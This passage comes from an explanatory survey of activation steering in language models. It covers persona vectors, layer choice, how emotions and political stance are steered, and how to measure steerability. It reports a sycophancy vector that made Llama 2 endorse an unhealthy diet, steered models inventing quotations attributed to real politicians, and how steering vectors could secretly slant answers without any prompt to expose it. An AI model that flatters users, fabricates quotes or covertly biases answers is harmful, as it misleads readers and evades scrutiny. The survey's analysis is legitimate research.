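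where h is the hidden state at the answer letter and N is the number of questions. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out. The letters themselves don't cancel in any one pair, so the desired answer has to be A about as often as B, or v will partly be a preference for a letter. The whole procedure takes less than five minutes on one graphics card.

Panickssery and colleagues studied chat models' behaviour rather than their style. One of their vectors represents sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called it a great idea at α = 2 and advised against it at α = −2.

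Matched pairs are hard to write for a property like "sounds like Shakespeare". Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, instead used labelled collections of text: Yelp restaurant reviews for sentiment, Reddit comments for emotion, and Shakespeare's lines alongside modern versions. They subtracted the average hidden state for the other styles from the average for the target style, as Diallo and colleagues later did for joy. They also tried optimised vectors, which steered less strongly and took about 150 hours to compute for the restaurant reviews, while recording hidden states took at most 8 hours for each collection.

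Without matched pairs, though, subject matter can leak into the vector. Suppose one entry of the hidden state tracks food and another tracks sentiment. A matched pair about soup might give (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their difference, (0, 2), has no food component. If unmatched positive reviews average (3, 1) and negative ones average (2, −1), the difference is (1, 2), which also pushes towards food. Konen and colleagues saw this when they steered a model towards positive sentiment and it described a family's day in 1980 as a sequence of excellent meals. Their positive and negative examples were both restaurant reviews, so food would have cancelled out if both had mentioned it equally. Perhaps happy customers write about the food and unhappy ones about the service.

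### The persona-vector recipe from start to finish

Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the collection of contrasting text. Their recipe needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language, and they call the result a persona vector. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, applied it to six traits. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, it works like this:

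1. A large language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages jokes and the other discourages them. It also writes 20 questions that leave room for humour.
2. Qwen answers every question under every prompt, which gives 5 × 2 × 20 = 200 answers.
3. A judge model scores the answers for the trait and for coherence, so that the user can discard failures. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the same recipe, requires at least 50 out of 100 on both.
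4. The user runs the remaining answers through Qwen again, records the hidden states at each layer, and averages them over all the tokens of each answer.
5. The average for the serious answers, subtracted from the average for the humorous ones, gives one candidate vector per layer.
6. A search at every fourth layer finds where steering works best. For most traits this was layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B.
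7. For a new question, the user adds αv to the hidden state of every token in the answer at that layer. The judge then scores answers at several values of α for humour and coherence.

After step 5, the user no longer needs the instruction to be funny. The difference it made to the hidden states is now a vector, which the user can scale up, scale down or subtract. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using negative strengths to undo unwanted personality changes from fine-tuning.

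Automation makes producing many vectors practical. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from a list of 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic", and used 2,400 answers for each side of a trait. But a vector represents whatever the prompts contrasted, which may differ from its label. In *PERSONA* (2026), the prompts for the trait "consistent" contrast traditional and established methods with innovative ones. The resulting vector should make a model more conventional, which is not what most people mean by "consistent".

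### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Most researchers steer near the middle of the model. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. In the same model, the hidden states for the two kinds of answer began to separate about a third of the way up. For refusals, the separation appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. Konen and colleagues used layers 18 to 20 of 33, and *Persona Matters* uses the layer about halfway through the model.

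This rule of thumb has exceptions. Turner and colleagues made a vector for weddings and added it at each layer of GPT-2 XL in turn. It worked best at layer 6 of 48, where over 90 percent of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without steering. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to redirect sentences from one named entity to another in two small models. Steering at the middle layer had no effect on either model.

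Billa proposes a quick test to run before steering. It multiplies the hidden states at each layer by the output embeddings and checks how clearly the concept appears in the resulting word scores. Across 24 concepts and five models, the test's best score for each concept predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 (1 means the rankings match exactly). The correlations for predicting the best layer varied more, from 0.63 to 0.92. The test depends on a concept having two clear sides that show in single words, so it may be a weaker guide to a quality like irony.

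Methods also differ in which tokens they change. Turner and colleagues added the vector only at the start of the prompt, and later tokens picked up the change through attention. Like a learned prefix, this method could lose influence as the text grows. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector to every token after the prompt, so it keeps acting directly as the model writes.

### What the later layers do with the vector

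A layer computes an update f(h) and adds it to h. With the vector in place, the result is h + αv + f(h + αv), so steering has changed it by

αv + [f(h + αv) − f(h)]

The first term is the same for every token, while the second depends on h because f is not linear. No f follows the last layer, so a vector added there contributes only the constant term and acts as a static word bias (apart from the final rescaling).

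The three-word model from the section on LM-Steer can show how a constant vector has different effects in different contexts. Its context vector had three entries: one that is high when a judgement is due, one for pleasantness and one for objects. Suppose the hidden state has a fourth entry, mood, which the output embeddings don't use, and that v adds 1 to mood and 0 to the other entries. One unit of the feed-forward network computes max(0, judgement + mood − 1) and adds the result to pleasantness. Judgement is 1 in context A ("The soup was") and 0 in context B ("She put the soup on the").

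| Context | α | Unit's output | Probability of "lovely" | Probability of "table" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, expects a judgement | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| B, expects an object | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

At α = 1, the vector makes pleasant words more likely only where a judgement is due, as LM-Steer's matrix did. At α = 2, it also pushes the unit past its threshold in context B and does the same damage there as a static bias. Real networks have thousands of such units in each layer, and too large an α presumably activates many of them in contexts where they should be inactive.

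If every token carries the vector, all the value vectors in an attention layer shift by αW_V v. Because the attention weights sum to one, the layer's output shifts by the same amount wherever the attention goes. This ignores the rescaling before each layer and any change in the attention weights. If only the answer carries the vector, the shift is proportional to the share of attention the answer receives, so it tends to grow as the answer gets longer.

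In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors in two models to improve their answers to maths problems, one vector at a time, each for a single layer. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, recovered about three quarters of the improvement. One layer earlier, the vector worked mostly through the feed-forward network and hardly changed the attention patterns. It also made words that describe a process more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution".

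They also tracked the effect of vectors added at earlier layers through the rest of the model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. One layer after the injection, the change in each token's hidden state had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. In later layers, the changes differed more from token to token, though the similarity stayed above 0.3, and near the output they became more alike again. So for a vector added in the middle of the model, the part of the change that all tokens share works like a static bias by the time it reaches the output, and the rest depends on context.

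The change that reached a later layer was also nearly orthogonal to the vector trained for that layer. This is a good reason to extract a new vector for each layer, as the persona recipe does, instead of reusing one layer's vector at another. However, these vectors were trained by reinforcement learning on maths, and a vector for cheerfulness may not affect later layers in the same way.

Izawa and colleagues computed persona vectors for six personality traits, separately for the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward network. The persona direction in the hidden state changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and then hardly changed. When they added a vector to the output of one component at a time, only these attention layers produced a strong effect. Within them, three attention heads, which are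 parallel units that each gather information from the text separately, produced most of the effect for all six traits.

The way the vector is built may partly explain this. The contrast lies in the system prompts, and an instruction there can reach the tokens of the answer only through attention. Those three heads might therefore carry instructions about manner in general, and Izawa and colleagues describe them as affecting style more than facts. A vector built from restaurant reviews, which contain no instructions, could depend on other parts of the model.

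### Why the effect is not proportional to the strength

Each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard length before using it, so the direction matters more than the length. Suppose that h has length 100 and that v has length 10 and is at right angles to it. Adding αv turns the hidden state by an angle θ, where

tan θ = 10α / 100

The last two columns below give the lengths of the original part and the steering part after rescaling the sum to 100.

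| α | Angle | Original part | Steering part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.7° | 99.5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 26.6° | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| 10 | 45.0° | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 20 | 63.4° | 44.7 | 89.4 |
| 50 | 78.7° | 19.6 | 98.1 |

Raising α from 0 to 10 turns the state by 45 degrees, and raising it from 10 to 20 adds only another 18. At small strengths, the steering part grows in proportion to α, while the loss from the original part grows roughly with the square of α. Doubling α from 1 to 2 doubles the steering part but roughly quadruples the loss, from 0.5 percent to about 2 percent. That loss is still small, which helps explain why weak steering often reduces fluency so little. By α = 20, the original part, which includes the information the model had computed about grammar and subject, has shrunk by more than half.

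Adding the vector also lengthens the hidden state h, from 100 to 141 at α = 10. Later layers rescale the state before computing their updates, so the updates don't grow with it, and each one changes its direction less. Strong steering is therefore also harder for later layers to correct.

Real steering vectors are seldom exactly at right angles to the hidden state, so the same α affects different tokens differently. Values of α from different papers are not comparable either. *Selective Steering* (2026) rescales the difference of means to length 1, whereas Konen and colleagues leave its length unchanged. The number of steered layers also matters. Konen and colleagues steered three layers at strengths of around 1, while Diallo and colleagues steered every layer at strengths of up to 0.35. If the vectors in all 32 layers of a model had the same direction and length, an α of 0.15 at each layer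 would add up to 4.8.

### Does sentiment lie along a direction?

Adding a vector makes sense only if a property corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds for sentiment, a hidden state's position along some direction shows how positive the text is, and moving the state along that direction changes the sentiment of what the model writes.

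There is good evidence that hidden states contain information about sentiment. Konen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative restaurant reviews using only the hidden states of Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. From the third layer onwards, the area under the curve was at least 0.97, so a random positive review scored higher than a random negative one at least 97 percent of the time. In layers 18 to 20, the separation was almost perfect. Panickssery and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues (2023), whose work supports a linear representation of sentiment. They found that a difference of means gives much the same direction as principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main axis of variation.

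A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so the steering experiments are stronger evidence. Konen and colleagues added the sentiment vector while Alpaca answered 49 open-ended questions. The answers became more positive or more negative depending on the vector's sign, though steering in the positive direction worked better. The vector changed almost nothing in the answers to 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a cheerful, accurate assistant, but a short factual answer also leaves little room for sentiment.

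The idea of a single sentiment direction is harder to defend. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same behaviour. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. The thesis covers 36 traits of chat assistants rather than sentiment, and concludes that a straight line is often too simple a model of such traits, which would help explain why steering fails on some inputs. Sentiment is probably one of the easier cases, since a text usually falls somewhere between very negative and very positive. Emotions don't form a single scale, and human readers of steered text noticed the difference.

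### What 190 readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues ran what they describe as the first human evaluation of steering with hidden-state vectors. They steered towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, and had the model respond to 19 prompts, such as "Write a letter to your parents". Of the 227 people they recruited, 190 remained after a test of emotion recognition and a check for rushed answers. Each prompt had 48 texts, including six copies of the same unsteered one, and ten people each rated all 48 from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility.

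Diallo and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a variant of Llama 3 made to refuse less, because it responded better to emotional steering than standard Llama 3 in their early tests. Steering may therefore work less well on ordinary chat models, particularly for anger and disgust, which safety training tends to discourage.

These are the average ratings for the emotion that the vector was meant to produce, with comprehensibility for three of the emotions:

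| Rating | Strength 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Comprehensibility, steering to anger | 5.91 | 5.66 | 5.16 | 4.10 |
| Comprehensibility, steering to disgust | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.66 | 2.77 |
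| Comprehensibility, steering to fear | 5.79 | 5.69 | 5.22 | 4.11 |

The vector for surprise lowered the surprise rating from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at full strength, and the ratings for the other five emotions fell too. It also caused one of the steepest drops in comprehensibility. A shortage of examples can't explain the failure, because the vector for surprise came from 5,839 comments and the successful one for fear came from only 814.

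Diallo and colleagues recommend a cautious strength of about 0.15, because comprehensibility starts to fall beyond it. At 0.15, the intended emotion rose by only 0.7 to 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. At 0.25, fear rose by 3.2 points, while comprehensibility dropped by less than 0.6. Someone generating a ghost story would probably accept that drop, but for disgust, comprehensibility drops twice as much at the same strength. The recommendation applies only to this model with vectors in every layer.

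The published effect sizes are values of partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The study's summary gives 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise, which measure how much the rating for each emotion depended on which emotion the model was steered towards. The effects of steering strength are smaller for disgust (0.291) and fear (0.113), and about the same for surprise (0.043). But the effects of steering strength are averaged over all the target emotions, including joy, and steering towards joy would not be expected to raise disgust.

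The interaction between target and strength is more informative, because it is large when an emotion's rating rises with strength for steering toward that emotion but not toward the others. The interaction was indeed largest for disgust (0.238) and fear (0.179), followed by joy (0.125), anger (0.117) and sadness (0.098). Surprise showed almost no effect (0.013).

Readers often saw more than one emotion. As steering towards anger increased, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.70 to 2.68. Steering towards disgust raised anger from 1.00 to 3.09 at a strength of 0.30, and steering towards fear raised sadness. Diallo and colleagues attribute this to the way people perceive emotions, but the construction of the vectors probably contributes. For the anger vector, they subtracted the mean of six other averages: disgust, fear, sadness, joy, surprise and neutral. If the four unpleasant emotions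 share a component n and the other three lack it, the subtraction leaves

n − (3/6)n = n/2

so half of the general unpleasantness stays in the vector. Subtracting only the averages for disgust, fear and sadness would remove it, and might give a purer anger.

Diallo and colleagues compared the emotion classifier with human readers by correlating its average score for each emotion with the average human rating across the eight steering strengths. The correlations were 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776. They measure agreement about emotional intensity, although the study's summary presents them as agreement about text quality. Each correlation also rests on only eight points, and any two curves that rise together will correlate highly. At full strength, the classifier scored disgust and fear close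 to its maximum, while the average human rating never reached 5 out of 7. The classifier is reasonable for checking whether more steering produces more of an emotion, but it is a poor guide to how strong that emotion will seem to a reader.

The automatic judge of comprehensibility was the same language model that had written the texts. Its ratings began to fall at about the same steering strengths as the human ratings.

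Each average in the table covers 190 readers but only 19 texts, because the model wrote a single text for each combination of prompt, emotion and strength. This may be why some of the curves are uneven. Fear, for example, dipped from 2.29 at a strength of 0.10 to 2.17 at 0.15 before rising again. The significance tests treat the readers as the sample, so they show that other readers would probably react to these texts in the same way. It is less certain that a second set of texts from the same vectors would get the same ratings, and generating several texts for each combination would be an easy way to check.

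## Controlling stance and political framing

Text can be cheerful about nothing in particular, but a stance needs a target, and tone is a poor guide to it. A congestion charge can serve as the example again:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Stance on the charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Scrapping the congestion charge would be a disaster." | Negative | For |
| "The centre was lovely before the congestion charge." | Positive | Against |
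| "Since the charge began, traffic has fallen." | Neutral | For, by choice of fact |
| "Since the charge began, three shops have closed." | Neutral | Against, by choice of fact |

Steering the first sentence towards positive sentiment might give "Scrapping the congestion charge would be a delight", which reverses the original stance. The last two sentences contain no opinion, but a newspaper could favour either side by printing one and leaving out the other.

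*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks. For stance, the model must also identify whether a statement supports or opposes its target. Most researchers have therefore looked for a general left-right direction and relied on the model to determine what "left" or "right" means for each subject.

### The LM-Switch case study

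*LM-Switch*, the first version of the LM-Steer paper, includes a case study on political stance that the version published in 2024 leaves out. Han and colleagues collected English tweets about the war in Ukraine from May to August 2022. Two people labelled them and agreed on 454 pro-Russia and 290 anti-Russia tweets. The search terms were mostly pro-Russian slogans, such as "standwithPutin", so many of the anti-Russia tweets may be replies that repeat the other side's words. That would make the two groups harder to separate by vocabulary, which LM-Steer mainly relies on.

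The steered model then continued five openings suggested by ChatGPT. These are three of them, at the two extreme settings and without steering:

| Opening | Anti-Russia | Unsteered | Pro-Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea | "an invasion of Ukraine's sovereign territory" | "a geopolitical bloodbath" | "a geopolitical earthquake" |
| NATO expansion | "Putin wants war" | Pressure is growing on NATO to halt a military build-up | The same opening sentences |
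| Russia's regime | Uses its control of the state "to crack down on dissent" | Profits from its control of the state | Uses the media to look like a "modern alternative to the West" |

The anti-Russia steer clearly changed the wording, and on NATO it also shifted the subject from the alliance's build-up to Putin's motives. The evidence that the pro-Russia steer worked is much weaker. The word "earthquake" is milder than "invasion" but doesn't express support for Russia, and the main text's example of pro-Russian writing on NATO is almost word for word what the model wrote without steering.

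The strength of a steer didn't always predict the stance of the text either. At half strength, the anti-Russia steer produced a passage about a secret NATO plan to encircle Russia. When the topic was Russia's regime, the pro-Russia steer produced praise for Putin's economic policy at half strength, but a description of his government's "propaganda" at full strength.

For the second half of the case study, Han and colleagues took five news events, chose two contrasting articles on each, and trained one steer per article. In two of these pairs, the steers brought out different parts of the same story. One pair covered a call by the European Union's chief diplomat for action on Indian fuel made from Russian oil. The steer trained on the *Times of India* article produced text about "action against India", while the Reuters steer produced text about tightening the sanctions rules. The other pair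 covered a bill to ban "no-fault" evictions in England. One continuation from the *Independent* steer reported the ban itself, while two of the five from the BBC steer reported that landlords would find it easier to repossess homes, in one case from antisocial tenants.

These differences may not come from the outlets' politics, because a steer trained on one article picks up whatever that article mentions. For a story about a Vauxhall factory, the *Telegraph* page appears from its web address to be a live blog on the markets, and the steer trained on it produced text about low-wage migration. Some of the output was also broken, including a sentence about an "assistant director" that repeated until it was cut off.

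Han and colleagues give only examples, with no success rate for either half of the case study. They name GPT-2 Large as the model in the main text, but say in the appendix that they trained the Russia steer on GPT-J. A simple test would have been to ask readers to guess the intended stance of unlabelled outputs. The examples show that LM-Steer can change political wording, but not how often the output takes the intended side.

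### A liberal-conservative direction

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered models from inside their layers. They prompted three chat models, each with about 7 billion weights, to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, and recorded the output of every attention head. For each head, they fitted a linear formula to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score from its output. Political scientists compute this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

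The formula's coefficients, θ, form a direction in the head's output. To steer, Kim and colleagues took the most predictive heads and changed each one's output x at every generated token:

x ← x + ασθ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations. A positive α should make the text more conservative.

The prompts contained little apart from a name, so the formulas might have picked up only the model's memory of well-known politicians. Kim and colleagues therefore tried the same formulas, without further training, on 400 news outlets whose slant human analysts had rated. The table gives the rank correlations for the 32 best heads together, followed by the correlation between α and the slant of steered text:

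| Model | Politicians' ideology | News outlets' slant | Steered text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.396 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.885 | 0.720 | 0.381 |

Politicians' ideology was easiest to predict from Vicuna, yet Vicuna responded least to steering.

In the steering test, the models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, with steering strength α between −30 and 30. GPT-4o rated the writer's ideology on a seven-point scale. All three models leaned liberal without steering and became more conservative on average as α rose. The effect on individual texts was less reliable. Based on the squared correlations, α accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in slant for Llama and 15 percent for Vicuna. Beyond ±30, fewer than 40 percent of the texts were coherent.

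At α = 20, Llama produced text calling for merit-based immigration and rejecting "socialism or globalism". At −20, it wrote about "systemic injustices" in the immigration system. Its conservative statement on same-sex marriage was contradictory, first saying that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage is between a man and a woman. The steering seems to have added a conservative position without removing the model's initial liberal one.

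The effect depended heavily on the layer. In Llama, steering heads below layer 22 gave a correlation of 0.540 between α and slant, while steering those from layer 22 upwards had no effect (−0.022). As in the tests by Subramani and colleagues, too little of the model probably remained after that point for steering to work. LM-Steer acts even later, but it learns each side's words directly, so this result doesn't rule out using it to steer stance.

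### The same position for different reasons

Kim and colleagues also tested steering on two events from after Llama 2's training data ended, giving the model a list of neutral facts about each. One was the ADVANCE Act, an American law to promote nuclear energy. The liberal and conservative versions both supported the law, so steering changed the model's reasons but not its stance. The liberal version stressed climate change and the clean-up of tribal lands, while the conservative version stressed dependence on fuel from Russia and China. The list mentioned the tribal lands and limits on fuel from Russia and China, but not climate change, which the model added.

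The correlation between α and rated slant was 0.479 for this law and 0.470 for the other event, a strike by American car workers. Each figure is based on only 21 essays.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found more drastic changes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and trained a classifier on the hidden states to separate Republicans from Democrats. At layer 18 of 32, the classifier's direction scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for a plain difference of means. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the classifier also uses a single direction. The difference of means may score lower because it picks up variation with other causes, such as the tweets' subjects.

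Tam then steered the model's continuations of 150 openings, changing the hidden state by 15 to 30 percent of its length. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a passage on fairer and more effective healthcare when steered left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Steering could also change answers to questions with no explicit political content. Asked for the best places to move to in the United States, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right.

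Tam concludes that the intervention "reliably flips stances", but she gives no success rate, and two of the five political examples she prints don't support this. Both versions opposed repealing Obamacare, with the left-steered one quoting a Democratic senator and the right-steered one citing medical charities. The left-steered version opposed adding seats to the Supreme Court, a proposal associated with Democrats, while the right-steered version called it a power grab by Trump and then defended its legality.

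The steered text also contained invented evidence. The "nightmare" sentence included a quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman, Mo Brooks, predicting a tax increase of 20 to 30 percent. Tam could find no source for it, or for similar statements that the model attributed to Barack Obama and others. The speakers were usually on the side a reader would expect, which makes such quotations easy to believe.

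Steering may not be the only cause, though. The model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan direction, and her table has no column for the unsteered model. Counting false quotations with and without steering would show how many steering adds.

### From one issue, task or country to another

Kim and colleagues derived their direction from politicians' names, without mentioning any issue, and it had some effect on all nine issues. It worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science. They suggest this is because people take a wider range of positions on the first two. Tam also derived a direction without focusing on one issue, using tweets on many subjects.

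Neither study tested a direction learned from one issue on another. A direction learned from texts about gun control might also affect texts about abortion, because American views on the two tend to go together, but this is a guess. There is even less reason to expect a direction learned from a dispute that doesn't follow party lines to affect other issues.

A single left-right direction also combines views that people can hold separately. A voter may want higher taxes on the rich and stricter limits on abortion, but steering a model to the left would change its stance on both issues. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, warn about this kind of confusion and instead learn vectors for several political dimensions.

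In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model with directions derived from DW-NOMINATE scores. The directions generalised well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating how people vote. Steering also affected liberal and conservative outputs differently, so reversing a direction's sign may not produce an equal and opposite effect.

The evidence from outside the United States covers prediction rather than steering. When Kim and colleagues applied their American formulas to 411 political parties in other countries, the correlation between the predictions and the parties' known positions fell to 0.531. The correlation was above 0.9 in Australia and New Zealand and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries.

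### Questionnaires and open-ended text

Many studies measure a model's politics with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It gives one score for economic views and another for social ones. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the test to seven models in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of the instructions. They also steered answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French by adding a difference of means to the outputs of attention heads, and report that this reliably moved the answers towards other ideological positions.

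A questionnaire is easy to run, and its fixed answers can be scored without a judge. But those answers may not match what the model writes when it answers in its own words. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues in which Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 often gave neutral answers or refused when the options were fixed, but expressed more right-leaning libertarian views in open-ended answers.

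The language of the questions also affects a model's stance. Aya-Expanse-8B scored as authoritarian and right-wing in Turkish, but its results in other languages were spread around the centre. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that, in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the country whose language the prompt used. A steering result in one language may therefore not hold in another.

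*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) tries to reduce such differences by mapping the steering vectors for different languages into a shared space. It makes the vectors from statements in the Political Compass Test and measures political bias with the same test, so an improvement might mean only that the model answers those statements differently.

Open-ended text is closer to what people read, but a person or a model has to judge it. Kim and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of only 21 essays, all by Llama, with those of ten people with a mix of party loyalties. Agreement was high (0.91, where 1 is perfect). But GPT-4o rated the writer's general ideology rather than support for a particular policy, so two essays in favour of the ADVANCE Act could get very different scores. In a study of stance, raters would need to judge separately whether the text supports its target, such as a policy, and what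 reasons it gives.

Two measures of open-ended text can also disagree. Kim and colleagues applied their own formulas to essays by the three unsteered models, and each model scored as slightly conservative on average. GPT-4o, however, had rated the unsteered statements in the steering test as liberal. The prompts differed: the essays were general overviews, while the statements began with "I believe that". Still, anyone steering a model to the political centre has to decide which measure defines it.

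### Balanced viewpoints and covert persuasion

Han and colleagues suggest using stance control to produce a range of viewpoints for news articles and to match a text to its audience's values so that readers are more receptive to it. Kim and colleagues propose using their formulas to monitor a model's slant as it writes, and also propose simulating the opinions of different groups.

Reducing political bias is another common aim. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), for example, trains a separate vector for each ideological axis in two models of 7 billion weights. Tam's attempt removed only some of the bias. She subtracted the part of the hidden state that lies along the partisan direction, which made a description of Bernie Sanders neutral. But the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", and some of its other answers still leaned left. Tam suggests that the remaining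 bias may lie in other directions or return in later layers. Kim and colleagues point out that political balance is not the same as fairness.

One objection to these methods is that they can slant text in secret. An instruction to favour one party has to appear in a prompt, which an employee might leak or a user might get the model to reveal. A steering vector is a list of numbers, so there is no written instruction to reveal, and the reader sees an ordinary answer. Propagandists would also want to match a message to an audience's values, so the proposed use differs from misuse mostly in who is steering and whether readers know.

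Han and colleagues reply that they do not aim to build a tool for manipulating public opinion and that they use their toxicity steer only to reduce toxicity. But reversing the sign of ε makes the same steer increase toxicity, and a later version of their paper includes text steered that way. For stance, they trained and demonstrated steering in both directions from the start.

Kim and colleagues warn more directly that companies could use steering to give users deliberately biased answers without public debate. They place the responsibility on users and on the organisations that deploy the models, call for safeguards, and argue that open research helps others to detect misuse. The argument about detection is strongest for open models, because Kim and colleagues' method has to read a model's activations. Outsiders who suspect a commercial chatbot of a hidden slant can usually examine only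 its answers.

Neither these two papers nor Tam's tested whether steered text changes readers' opinions. Anyone using it for persuasion would also have to deal with the self-contradictions and invented quotations, though a propagandist might not be deterred by the quotations.

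## How control holds across traits, inputs, tasks and combinations

Steering that works on average can still fail on individual texts, as Kim and colleagues showed with political statements. Other researchers have measured a vector's effect on each input separately and looked for ways to predict whether a vector will work.

### Measuring steerability

The usual test gives the model a question with two possible answers, one that shows the desired trait and one that shows its opposite. The logit difference measures which answer the model prefers:

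m = logit(target answer) − logit(opposite answer)

Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits m against the steering strength α. Tan, Chanin and colleagues introduced this measure in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) and computed it from seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They used logits rather than probabilities because the softmax, which converts logits to probabilities, makes the relationship less linear.

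Suppose a vector for cheerfulness acts on four questions, each with a cheerful and a gloomy answer. The table gives m at three strengths.

| Question | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The average slope is positive, but on question 4 the vector makes the model gloomier. If the two answers were the only options, the probability of the cheerful one would fall from 73 percent at α = 0 to 50 percent at α = 1. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable.

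A positive slope doesn't guarantee the desired answer either. If m starts at −10 and the slope is 2, m is still −8 at α = 1, so the model will almost certainly give the gloomy answer.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to study this variation systematically. They tested 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions, written by a language model, about a model's personality and attitudes. One dataset tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They made a vector for each dataset with the paired-answer method of Panickssery and colleagues, and applied it to the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion).

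Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including some negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some datasets had two clusters of slopes, which suggests that something other than the trait determined the outcome.

The answer format caused part of this variation. Even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters, the models were easier to steer when the target answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. "Yes" and "no" had a similar effect. Balancing the data removes a preference for A from the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector whether the target answer is A or B. These format effects explained a large part of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

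Free text has no answer letters, so this bias can't affect a steered letter or review. But other accidental features of a prompt could have a similar effect and would be harder to find.

Tan and colleagues also added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The vectors steered somewhat less well on average with the changed prompts, but the traits that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy. The rank correlation between steerability with the original prompts and with the changed ones was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen.

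They then compared each transferred vector with one made for the new prompt:

relative steerability = slope with the transferred vector / slope with the new prompt's own vector

This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

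The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer for both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are limited evidence for such a general conclusion, but it led other researchers to examine whether the training examples explain why some datasets are easier to steer.

### Training pairs that disagree

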